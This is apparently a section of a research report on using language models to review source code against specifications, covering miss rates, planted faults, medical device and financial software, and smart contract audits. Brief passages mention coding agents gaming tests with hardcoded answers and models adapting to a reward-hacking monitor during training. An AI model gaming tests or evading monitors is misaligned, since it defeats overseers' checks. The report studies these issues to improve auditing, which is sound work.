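A majority vote also discards warnings that only one reviewer raises. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An auditor can't tell from the votes alone which dissenter is right but can have a person check each objection, so it makes sense to follow up a single warning even when the other reviewers disagree.

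Unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those (9%) their shared answer differed from the majority view of 100 human raters.

### When a published rate applies to a new audit

A benchmark's miss rate and false-alarm rate carry over to another set of requirements if the reviewer's chance of each verdict depends only on whether the program meets the requirement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this condition formally. In practice the verdict depends on much else, so four things need to match:

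- the mix of violations
- the kind of specification
- the information and instructions that the reviewer receives
- the behaviour of the authors, which must not change in response to the reviewer

A miss rate is an average across kinds of violation, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of hardcoded answers and 60% of missing features. Its miss rate is 10.5% on a benchmark where 90% of violations are hardcoded answers and the rest are missing features, but 32.5% in an audit with equal numbers of both.

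A reviewer's error rates can also depend on who wrote the code, because different authors make different mistakes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured its accuracy with Youden's $J$, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance. $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. A company that measured its reviewer on one coding model's programs would need to measure again after switching to another coding model.

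Specifications differ in how much they leave open. Error rates measured on contest problems, which define every output, are weak evidence of how reviewers will do on a specification that leaves a term such as "not in use" undefined. In RTLReviewBench, the only module that all 12 reviewers failed on had a specification that didn't match its reference version.

Even the order of the reviewer's answer can change its error rates, so an auditor who changes a prompt, even to improve it, can no longer quote the old rates. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason second. Asking three of the weaker models to trace the circuit's logic and give the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Reversing the order alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while the instruction to trace the logic did not raise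 it on its own.

Code authors who see a reviewer's verdicts may adapt to them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a reviewer's accuracy before a model's training was a poor predictor of the reviewer's success during training.

### Measuring a miss rate with planted violations

An organisation can measure its reviewer's miss rate by planting violations. It takes code that people have already checked, changes copies to break particular requirements, and runs the reviewer exactly as in a real audit. The miss rate is the share of planted violations that the reviewer marks as compliant.

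Sampling the requirements that the reviewer passed would avoid the artificial faults, but it is inefficient. The lenient reviewer's 371 approvals contain 10 violations, and a person who checked 50 approvals at random would have almost a one-in-four chance of finding no violations.

Each planted error must break a requirement. Deleting the rule for years divisible by 400 from the February function breaks one, because the function then returns 28 for the year 2000. Changing `year % 400 == 0` to `year % 400 < 1` leaves the function's behavior unchanged, because the remainder is never negative. Mahmud found that six of an original 120 "faulty" circuits were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the recorded misses.

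The organisation should count a planted fault as caught only if the reviewer identifies that fault. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of Mahmud's faulty circuits but correctly explained only 41%. If the reviewer derives its own list of requirements, it should also start from the original document during the test, so that the test includes violations it misses because it left the relevant requirement off its list.

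#### How many plants

To estimate a miss rate to within $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, the organisation needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, m(1-m)}{d^2}$$

plants. For a miss rate near 50%, that is 96 plants for a margin of 10 percentage points and 385 for a margin of 5.

The miss rate $m$ also gives an estimate of how many violations the real audit missed. If people confirm $F$ of the reviewer's alarms as violations, about $F \times m/(1-m)$ more remain undetected. Suppose the lenient reviewer misses 48 of 96 planted violations, which puts its miss rate between about 40% and 60%. If the real audit has 10 confirmed violations, between 7 and 15 more probably remain. The actual range is wider because the count of 10 is also subject to chance.

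To show that a miss rate is below 5%, 59 plants without a miss are enough, as calculated earlier for gamed programs. But a reviewer with a true miss rate of 2% would pass that test only 30% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few misses gives the same assurance and is fairer to a good reviewer:

| Plants | Misses allowed | Chance that a reviewer with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
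| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

Even a proven miss rate of 5% would leave only a 36% chance of finding all 20 violations. A 95% chance requires a miss rate of 0.26%, and to demonstrate that rate, the reviewer would have to catch all of about 1,170 planted violations. Few organisations could write and confirm that many, so planting violations can show that a reviewer is useful but can hardly justify relying on the reviewer alone.

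#### The limits of planted faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real fault from a code-writing model and a planted one that changed a single operation. The 12 reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). If that roughly threefold ratio held elsewhere, a reviewer that missed 4% of planted faults would miss about 12% of natural violations. Its chance of finding all 20 violations would then be 8%, rather than the 44% implied by a 4% miss rate.

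*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger difference. Its best reviewer had an F1 of 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real pull requests. Most of that gap may come from differences in change size and labelling rather than from planting. The typical real change was 117 lines long, while the typical planted one was 5 lines, and the labels for the real bugs came automatically from the lines a fix changed. Mahmud's comparison is smaller but better controlled, because the design and its correct version stayed the same.

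Careful planting can at least produce faults that look natural. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from real ones. But a planted fault that looks natural may still be easier or harder to find than a real one. If a model writes the planted faults, it may also overlook the same kinds of violation as the reviewer.

An organisation with a long record of repairs can also undo some of its past fixes and check whether the reviewer finds the restored faults. These faults arose naturally in the organisation's own code, under its own specifications. But the sample excludes faults that nobody has found, so the measured miss rate may be too low.

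## Medical device software

Medical device software has documentation that most programs in the studies above lacked. Regulators expect its manufacturer to write down the requirements, identify the dangers those requirements control, and keep a record linking them to the code and the tests. An auditor examines this record as well as the program.

### The standards and rules in force

Two international standards shape most of the documentation for medical device software. ISO 14971:2019 covers risk management for the whole device. It requires the manufacturer to list the ways the device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and decide how to control them. IEC 62304 (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2006) covers the processes for developing and maintaining the software, so a reviewer that reads only code can't tell whether the manufacturer followed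 it. An auditor has to check the code against the manufacturer's own requirements because IEC 62304 doesn't specify what a pump or a heart monitor must do.

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer assigns the software to a safety class according to the harm a failure could cause. The testing company HelpMeTest summarises the three classes in *FDA Software Validation Testing*:

- Class A: a failure can't harm anyone's health.
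- Class B: a failure could hurt someone, but not seriously.
- Class C: a failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

According to IntuitionLabs, a firm that provides AI training to drug companies, a manufacturer classifying its software has to assume that the software will fail. A favourable code review therefore can't move software into a lower class.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification risk-based and added requirements for older software. A second edition was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The draft would merge classes B and C into one level, as the certification body NSF explains in *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

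The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies whole devices on a separate scale, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a controlled rate, is usually Class II. The software that limits its doses would probably be class C under IEC 62304, because an overdose can kill.

A new version of the US quality regulation took effect on February 2, 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for a device maker's quality management system (the procedures and records it uses to keep products to specification). FDA also publishes two nonbinding guidance documents. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers the software in a device. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers the software a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality management system,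 and replaces only the last section of the older document.

In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses many devices before they go on sale. It must document its assessment well enough for outsiders to check, and the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, or 15 for implants, as Suzuki (2026) explains in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. From 2028, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems in such devices to log events and perform consistently, but those duties don't apply to AI tools used to review a device's code.

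Hospitals that write software for their own use can avoid the outside assessment. *The AMPEL Platform* (Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists three main conditions: the software stays within one legal entity, no comparable product is on the market, and the hospital has an appropriate quality management system. The hospital's own checks matter more in these cases because no notified body repeats them.

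#### Validating the reviewer

A manufacturer that uses a language model to review device code would probably have to validate the model for that purpose. In its 2002 guidance, FDA said that software used to automate device design or testing needs validation, and advised that testing tools be at least as good as the product they help to develop.

FDA's 2026 guidance explicitly covers machine-learning tools and bases the amount of validation on the risk. A function has a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe. FDA gives the example of a system that automatically restocks production materials. The risk is not high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it is high if the software also does that check.

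Even when a person sees every alarm a code reviewer raises, nobody checks the requirements it passes. A missed violation therefore gets no more human attention than the wrong material does in the second case, though the reviewer may look like the first case.

### From hazard to test

In its 2002 guidance, FDA recommends *traceability analysis*, following the links between the risk analysis, requirements, design, code and tests in both directions. An auditor finds missing work by checking that every requirement leads to a piece of design, that the design leads to code, and that tests cover the code. Tracing every module and test back to the design and the risk analysis finds code that nobody asked for. It could also expose special-casing, since a list of stored test answers implements no requirement.

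In an invented example, a pump gives a hospital patient a dose of painkiller on request. Too much of the drug in a short time can stop the patient's breathing.

| Link | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient gets too much painkiller in a short time and stops breathing |
| Requirement | The pump must not deliver more than 10 mg in any 60-minute period |
| Design | Before each dose, add up the recent doses and refuse the request if the total would exceed the limit |
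| Code | The function `allow_dose` |
| Tests | Four calls to `allow_dose` |

The function receives the doses already given, the current time in minutes and the requested dose:

```python
def allow_dose(history, now, dose):
    # history holds (minute, mg) for each dose already given
    recent = sum(mg for minute, mg in history
                 if minute // 60 == now // 60)
    return recent + dose <= 10

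assert allow_dose([], 5, 10)            # exactly the limit
assert not allow_dose([], 5, 11)        # one dose over the limit
assert not allow_dose([(5, 6)], 35, 5)  # 11 mg in half an hour
assert allow_dose([(5, 10)], 70, 10)    # 65 minutes apart
```

All four tests pass, but `minute // 60` gives the clock hour, so the function counts only doses given since that hour began. A patient who receives 10 mg at minute 55 can receive another 10 mg at minute 65, which is twice the limit in ten minutes.

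An auditor who checked only that every link exists would find nothing wrong. Measured test coverage would also be complete, because the four tests run every line and produce both outcomes of every condition. The FDA warns that such coverage isn't enough for software whose failure would be serious.

Tests at random times would have exposed the fault. Two 10 mg doses given 30 minutes apart fall in different clock hours half the time, so ten such tests at random times would all miss the fault only about once in 1,000 attempts. FDA calls this statistical testing and recommends adding it once the ordinary tests pass.

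#### What a reviewer would need to see

A reviewer needs the exact wording of the requirement to catch the fault. If someone had shortened it to "10 mg per hour", the code would satisfy one reasonable reading. The risk analysis would then help, because the patient's breathing depends on how much of the drug is in the body, not on when a new clock hour begins.

The tests are also useful because they show which situations nobody tried. None of the four tests has two doses less than 60 minutes apart that fall in different clock hours. A reviewer that can run code could try that case and report the exact inputs that produce an overdose, and a developer can confirm the result in seconds.

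Changing the condition to `now - minute < 60` repairs the function. It then allows a second full dose exactly 60 minutes after the first. Whether the requirement permits that depends on whether a 60-minute period includes both its first and last instants. A reviewer should ask the manufacturer instead of reporting a violation.

Even the repaired function protects the patient only if the rest of the program uses it properly. The reviewer would have to see enough of the code to answer several questions:

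- Does every way of starting a dose call `allow_dose`, including a nurse's override?
- Does the history include every dose, and does it survive a change of battery?
- What happens to `now` if someone resets the clock?
- Does the program convert milligrams to millilitres with the right drug concentration?

The reviewer has to check these points again after every update. FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and 192 of those to defects introduced by changes after the first release. If an update adds the nurse's override without calling `allow_dose`, a reviewer that sees only the changed lines is unlikely to notice the missing call.

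### Language models on medical device documents

In October 2026, Suzuki tested whether commercial models return the same verdict when they get the same request twice. Each request contained one item to assess and public FDA documents about a blood glucose meter. For example, one item was whether a study used at least two meters and took at least ten measurements per glucose level with each. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki did not measure how accurate the verdicts were or how well the models read source code.

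Seven models, each accessed through two services, received 70 such requests five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed their verdict on at least one request. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in the next and "Cannot determine" in the other three.

The first two columns of figures below show how many of the 70 requests had answers that changed within one day. The last column takes Suzuki's probability that two runs disagree and applies it to an audit of 400 items.

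| Model and service | Verdict changed | Cited passage changed | Verdicts that would differ between two audits of 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude API | 13 | 42 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 55 |

The hypothetical audit in the previous section had 20 violations among its 400 requirements. If these rates applied there, at least as many verdicts could change by chance as there were violations. Some changes would be between "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine", and these would do little harm because both verdicts should send the item to a person.

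Gemini 3.8 Flash may be unstable despite its zeros. Five identical answers to a request rule out only a greater than 45% chance that the answer changes on each run, and one of the Gemini verdicts did change between the two days.

Users can't rely on a model's settings to make its output repeatable. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. But Suzuki cites a March 2026 preprint by Rover and colleagues in which repeated outputs at temperature zero were identical only 22% of the time on average, for the two models tested on every task. One cause is that providers process many users' requests together. The grouping changes the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in a sum can change the next word. Many newer models also reject or ignore the temperature setting.

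#### The case for reproducible verdicts

Suzuki argues that a company should be able to regenerate any assessment behind a decision in its quality records. If the same inputs always give the same output, the company can change a document or a model, run the assessment again and know that any difference comes from the change. Otherwise, it would need repeated runs to separate the effects of the change from random variation.

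Unstable verdicts also make it possible to repeat a review until it gives the desired answer. Suppose a reviewer passes a certain violation in 30% of runs. Someone who runs it five times gets at least one pass with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

An auditor should therefore ask for the record of every run, not only the last one.

Suzuki built a system that gave identical outputs for all 776 assessments of glucose meters, even after interruptions and on a second machine with the same type of graphics processor. On a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. Suzuki's employer sells the system, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results.

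A reviewer that produces identical outputs on every run can still be wrong. If it misreads the dose limit, it will repeat the error every time. Repeated runs of an unstable reviewer might disagree and alert someone to the error, although a company could get a similar warning by deliberately varying the settings of a reproducible system.

No regulator requires identical outputs from such tools. A draft EU annex on AI in drug manufacturing would exclude language models from critical uses and allow only models with deterministic output. The annex was not final in October 2026, and its drafting group has discussed admitting generative models. The EU requires records to be kept for ten years, and it would be difficult to keep a system reproducible for that long because providers retire hosted models at a few months' notice. Suzuki recommends using models that a company can run and archive itself.

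#### Classifying devices

In *LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance*, Chattoraj and Joshi (2026) did measure accuracy, but on a different task. Their system reads a short description of a device and determines its FDA class and the type of application it needs. It combines Mistral 7B, a small language model, with a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts about 1,700 kinds of device.

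A domain expert labelled 120 descriptions, 80 real and 40 invented to be difficult. The system chose the right class for 89.1% and gave a completely correct answer for 87.6%. Mistral alone chose the right class for 79.5%. With 120 cases, the 89.1% has a sampling uncertainty of about 6 percentage points either way. A second expert helped Chattoraj and Joshi validate the design of the graph, but this did not test the system's answers.

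The system read no source code. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate devices the system placed in too low a class, which could escape necessary scrutiny, from those it placed in too high a class. The system made mistakes where the graph lacked links between regulations and devices, much as SPECA missed faults when its list of requirements was incomplete.

### Which general results carry over

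No published study appears to have measured how well language models check medical source code against a manufacturer's requirements or IEC 62304. The closest result in this report comes from iTrust, the Java health-care project in which GPT-5 found 86% of the correct links between requirements and files. Finding those links would help an auditor check a manufacturer's trace from requirements to code, but the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would notice a fault in the linked code.

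Reviewers do better with a good list of requirements. This probably holds for medical software too, and it is an advantage there because the manufacturer has already written the list and linked it to the code. If the manufacturer's documents prevented every miss caused by errors in extracting requirements and finding the code, the miss rate in the earlier three-step illustration would fall from 27% to 15%. Real documents have gaps and outdated links, so the improvement would be smaller.

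Reviewers will probably also keep reporting violations of requirements that aren't in the specification, but in medicine some of these false alarms are worth reading. If a reviewer reports that the pump accepts a negative dose, which no requirement forbids, the comment may reveal a danger that the risk analysis left out. A manufacturer could send such comments to the people responsible for the risk analysis and count them separately from alarms about the code.

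FDA's preference for independent review is consistent with the evidence that new tests written by a model that hadn't seen the author's work caught more faults. FDA suggests using staff who took no part in the design. Independence is harder to establish when language models both write and review the code, because two models can make the same mistakes even if neither has seen the other's output.

The measured error rates are much less likely to apply to medical device software. Most come from tests on Python programs, while a pump's software may be written in C for a small chip that controls a motor. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether an alarm will sound within two seconds on that chip. Rates of test gaming depend on the agents and how they are rewarded, and nobody appears to have measured them in medical projects.

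Precision would probably fall as well, because software that its manufacturer has already checked should contain fewer violations. If the code violated 2 rather than 20 of 400 requirements, the precision of the accurate reviewer in the previous section would drop from 74% to about 21%, even if its error rates stayed the same.

An average miss rate also counts a missed dose limit the same as a missed menu colour. The trace identifies the requirements that prevent serious harm, so an auditor can treat them differently. If 40 of the 400 requirements are in this group and each takes 15 minutes to check, people could check all 40 in ten hours, regardless of the language-model reviewer's results.

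## Financial software

Financial software must also meet written rules, but these come from more sources than a device maker's requirements do: card companies, lawmakers, bank supervisors and the company itself.

### The rules and who answers for compliance

| Text | What it covers | Who answers for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard (version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024) | Protection of card data | A qualified assessor, or the business itself in a self-assessment |
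| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Controls over financial reporting at companies listed in the US | The chief executive and finance chief, plus an outside audit firm at larger companies |
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (applies since January 2025) | Computer risks at banks, insurers and other financial firms | The firm's management body, under public supervisors |
| Bank supervisors' guidance on models | Programs that estimate quantities such as the risk that a borrower defaults | The bank, usually after validation by people who didn't build the model |

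Most of these texts don't specify what a particular program must compute. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company designs its own controls, such as requiring two people to approve any payment above a certain amount. If the payment program enforces that rule, the company's description of the control becomes part of the specification. DORA lists source-code reviews, where feasible, among the tests a firm can run, but it doesn't define what correct code would do.

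PCI DSS is more specific. For example, it forbids shops to keep a card's security code after the bank has approved the payment, even in encrypted form. This function may break the rule:

```python
def pay(card, amount):
    log.write(f"payment request: {card}")
    return bank.authorise(card, amount)
```

Every test of the payment itself would pass. The function could still fail to comply, depending on whether the text version of `card` includes the security code and what happens to the log afterwards. A reviewer has to check both elsewhere in the program.

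#### What a card-data assessor may leave to a model

The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes PCI DSS, calls AI "a tool, not an assessor" in *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments*. Its guidelines, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), allow assessors to use AI to review source code, policies, network diagrams and logs. But AI should not make the final decision on any individual requirement or interpret complex ones. The lead assessor and the assessor's company remain responsible for the outcome, including any mistakes the tool makes.

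In the audit of 400 requirements described earlier, the strict reviewer saved about 70 hours because people checked only the requirements it flagged. A card-data assessor also has to reach a decision on every requirement the model passed, so much of that saving disappears. However, the assessor may catch the model's misses if he or she examines the evidence rather than simply confirming the verdict.

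The guidelines also tell assessor companies to test their tools against known benchmarks and to use them only on the kinds of evidence they were tested on. A qualified person who did not develop the tool should check its accuracy. For source code, one way to check accuracy would be to plant violations and see whether the tool finds them. If a bank uses its own AI tool to monitor compliance, the assessor can't rely on that tool's verdicts and has to examine independent samples.

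### Turning rules into programs

A model that reads a rule and the facts of a case together can skip one of the rule's conditions without anyone noticing. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean privacy law. An agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 outside companies in June 2020. The law requires that people be able to look up such arrangements at any time, but the agency didn't publish the details until October 20, 2021. The model classified the agency as compliant because it had disclosed the arrangement, and did not account for the 16 months before the disclosure.

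Kim and colleagues therefore have GPT-5 translate each article of a law into code before anyone looks at a case. The code records when the article applies, what counts as compliance and how the article affects other articles. The system then turns each condition into questions about who acted, what they did, and when and where they did it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the questions from a description of the case, and the code determines the verdict. The system found the violation in the facial-image case because its questions included whether the agency had disclosed the arrangement in June 2020.

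The following table compares this method with asking Qwen2.5-7B directly which articles a case violates. The precision figures are approximate because they are calculated from the recall and F1 that Kim and colleagues report.

| Law | Misses, asked directly | Misses, with code | Precision, asked directly | Precision, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 4% | 16% | 30% | 98% |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 27% | 25% | 31% | 52% |
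| South Korean privacy law | 13% | 20% | 18% | 42% |

The code mainly removed false alarms. On two of the three laws, it missed more violations than the direct question did. The facial-image case, where the code caught a violation that a model had missed, is therefore not typical.

The benefit of Code-as-Auditor may also be small for a stronger model. On questions about US telemarketing rules, GPT-5 answered 90.7% correctly when asked directly, and Code-as-Auditor answered 92.0% correctly. On questions about US tax law, GPT-5 Mini scored 81.3% and Code-as-Auditor scored 82.7%. Differences this small could come from variation between runs.

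The way the system handles missing facts would also need to change for an audit. When the case description lacks a fact, the system defaults to finding no violation, as a court would if the accuser had not proved the case. An auditor who did the same would pass a requirement simply because evidence was missing. The system does record which questions it couldn't answer, and Kim and colleagues suggest using that list to decide what people should review.

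#### Chinese stock-exchange rules

In *Compliance-to-Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to finance. They took 361 regulations, counting each article as one, from the Beijing Stock Exchange's rules on subjects such as share buybacks, inside information and dividends. Experts divided these into 1,159 units, each recording who is bound, under what condition, what they must do and any context needed to interpret the rule. The experts also marked links between units, such as when one rule cancels another.

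Suppose a rule says that a controlling shareholder must announce a sale of shares at least 15 days in advance. The subject is the controlling shareholder, the condition is a sale, and the constraint is the 15 days' notice. A program to check the rule could look like this:

```python
def complies(seller, announced, sold):
    if seller != "controlling shareholder":
        return True                       # the rule doesn't apply
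    if announced is None:
        return False
    return (sold - announced).days >= 15
```

Li and colleagues created 307 programming tasks of this kind and counted how often a model's first attempt passed all the tests. The best model, Qwen3-8B, gave these results when its prompt included one worked example:

| What the model received | All 307 tasks | The 58 difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the regulation | 52–53% | Under 1% |
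| Units prepared by experts | 61% | 34–35% |
| Units and reasoning steps | 78% | 59–62% |

In 215 of the tasks, the model had to fill in only one or two missing lines. It wrote a whole program only in the difficult tasks, which are closest to real use, and it almost always failed those when given only the regulation's text. The 78% probably overstates what a company could expect, because the reasoning steps seem to come from the dataset itself. Experts had checked those steps, so a person had already worked out most of the logic.

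The expert-made units also helped only when combined with the worked example. Without an example, the overall score stayed between 52% and 54% whether the model received the units or the raw text, and no difficult program passed.

A company without experts would need a model to prepare the units, and models did this badly. The best one, DeepSeek-V3, had an F1 of 0.49 for finding where each unit begins and ends. Li and colleagues trace about 45% of failures in the fully automatic version of the system to this step. About 30% come from complicated logic, and 15% from mistakes with numbers or names, such as getting a date wrong by one day or confusing a "controlling shareholder" with an "actual controller". The code was written by small models from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

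#### What the code adds and where it can go wrong

Once a rule is written as a program, anyone can read the number 15 in the last line and test what happens at 14 and 15 days. The program also always returns the same verdict for the same facts, unlike most of the models Suzuki tested on medical documents.

If the translation is wrong, however, it's wrong in every case. If the model had ended the function with `return True`, the function would pass every sale that the shareholder announced, even one announced only the day before, which is the mistake in the facial-image case. If the rule means trading days and the program counts calendar days, it would pass some sales that came too early. The facts can also be wrong, for example if the database records when a company drafted an announcement instead of when it published it.

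Asking a model to check its own translation doesn't remove these errors. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 repeatedly revise and score its code, which they found necessary to get code that ran. They acknowledge that this shows the code is well formed, but not that it preserves the meaning of the law. Results got worse after the tenth round, and by the fourteenth the F1 score on the South Korean cases had dropped by 16 points.

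Li and colleagues' programs check a company's data, and Kim and colleagues' system judges what an organisation did. Neither audits the source code of an existing program. A broker's records could comply with the 15-day rule only because no controlling shareholder has tried to sell early, even though the broker's software would have allowed the sale.

A translated rule could still help with a source-code audit. The auditor could run the broker's program and the translated rule on the same invented sales, including one after 14 days, and investigate any differences in their results. Neither paper tests this method, which would miss any error that both programs share, such as one caused by the same misreading of "days".

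### Audits of smart contracts

The most direct evidence on financial source code comes from *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, including some that run exchanges or lend money. Their code is often public, and professional auditors publish the flaws they find. A thief who exploits a flaw can usually keep the money because nobody can reverse the transaction.

In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a collection of 120 flaws from 40 audits. The audits were public contests in which independent auditors competed to find flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original tests found 45.6% of the flaws in the collection.

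Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models in February and March 2026. They also added 22 flaws that thieves had exploited since mid-February, too late for any of the models to have seen them in training. Each agent received the code and wrote a report, and GPT-5 decided whether the report identified the known flaw.

| Model | Found, 120 contest flaws | Missed, 120 contest flaws | Found, real attacks | Missed, real attacks |
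|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 13 of 20 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 37.5% | 62.5% | 6 of 20 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (better of two set-ups) | 35.8% | 64.2% | Not reported | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 70.8% | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (better of two set-ups) | 29.2% | 70.8% | Not reported | |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 28.3% | 71.7% | Not reported | |
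| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 77.5% | 13 of 22 | 41% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 9 of 21 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 83.3% | Not reported | |

Even the best model missed more than half of the contest flaws. Some agents missed flaws because they ran out of time. Opus 4.5, for example, submitted reports on only 35 of the 40 audits in its better set-up.

The table's ranking of the models is less certain than it looks, because most of them had only one attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex found 27.5% of the contest flaws at low effort and 22.5% at high effort, a difference of six flaws that could easily be due to chance. On the real attacks, Opus 4.6 leads with 65%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Two of its 22 attempts produced no usable grade, and if both count as misses, it ties with GPT-5.3-Codex.

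About 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025, so the models may have read the published reports, and Opus 4.6's contest score may have depended on memory. Its higher score on the real attacks gives no sign of this, but the attacks involve a different mix of flaws, so the comparison can't rule it out.

Errors in the reference labels probably matter little here. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMbench and reported that at least four flaws labeled "high severity" can't be exploited in practice. If all four are among the 120 flaws, removing them would put Opus 4.6's score between 46% and 49%. GPT-5 was also a fairly reliable judge. In a separate test, it accepted all 120 reports that identified the right flaw and 3 of 120 that did not.

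#### False alarms and proof by attack

Neither EVMbench nor Peng and colleagues' version counts false alarms, so an agent could raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) measured precision by comparing automated systems' findings with human audit reports. Its three results were 1.0%, 2.5% and 19.8%. At 1%, an auditor would read about 100 alarms to find one that the human auditors had reported, though some of the other 99 may also be real flaws.

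A reviewer could prove that an alarm is correct by running the attack on a private copy of the blockchain, and a person could then check the result quickly. Agents can sometimes do this. In Peng and colleagues' tests on 24 contest flaws, the best agent scored 61%, with partial credit for taking some of the money. On the 22 flaws from real attacks, five agents had six hours per flaw, and none of their 110 attempts made a profit. An auditor who ignored every alarm without a working attack would therefore have discarded all the correct alarms about those 22 flaws.

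### Security flaws and violations of a specification

Almost any programmer would want to fix a general security flaw, whatever the program is for. One that is common in smart contracts looks like this in simplified form:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount <= account.balance:
        send(account.owner, amount)
        account.balance -= amount
```

On a blockchain, the owner of an account can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. That program can call `withdraw` again before the last line reduces the balance, and take the same money several times. This flaw is called *reentrancy*. A reviewer can report it without a specification, because nobody wants to pay out the same balance twice, and models have seen many examples in training.

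Now consider a function that charges a fee of 0.3% on a transfer:

```python
def fee(cents):
    return cents * 3 // 1000
```

If a function charges a 0.3% transfer fee and rounds it down to a whole cent, transfers of up to $3.33 are free. Someone could avoid the $3 fee on a $1,000 transfer by splitting it into a thousand $1 transfers. The specification may require rounding down or rounding up, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the function is correct.

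The results on smart contracts fit this distinction. Peng and colleagues report that nearly every agent found six of the 22 exploited flaws. These six were faults in single functions, such as a multiplication whose result could exceed the largest number the program can store. No agent found four of the others, and only one of eight agents found each of another five. Those flaws usually involved several contracts, or assumptions about which outside programs to trust. One contest flaw, like the fee above, concerned whether a calculation should round up or down, and all 26 combinations of model and settings missed it.

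A reviewer can also explicitly approve faulty code. None of the 26 reviewers found either of the two flaws in Sequence, a contract that checks signatures. Opus 4.6 listed one of the mechanisms involved as secure, which gave an auditor reading its report a reason not to examine that mechanism further.

Older tools can also check for general flaws. *SmartEval* (2026) compared a language-model auditor with Slither, a program that searches for known patterns and uses no language model. When the model reported a type of flaw, Slither found a flaw of the same type 79.4% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, and some of the matches may be coincidence because Slither reported about six issues per contract before revision. No such tool can check the fee function unless someone first gives it the correct rounding direction.

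A program can be secure and still violate its specification. Many digital currencies follow ERC-20, a public standard that sets rules for tokens so that different projects can work together (*SmartLLM*, 2025). One rule requires contracts to treat a transfer of zero tokens as a normal transfer. A contract that rejects such transfers loses nobody's money, and a security reviewer might approve of the extra check, but programs that rely on the rule could fail.

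A checklist helps the reviewer only if it is right. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) describes a contract that loses money through imprecise arithmetic. A model had written the instructions for checking the contract and left out imprecise arithmetic. GPT-5-nano followed them correctly and reported the contract as safe. The misses in Kamba and colleagues' audit of Ethereum software had the same cause.

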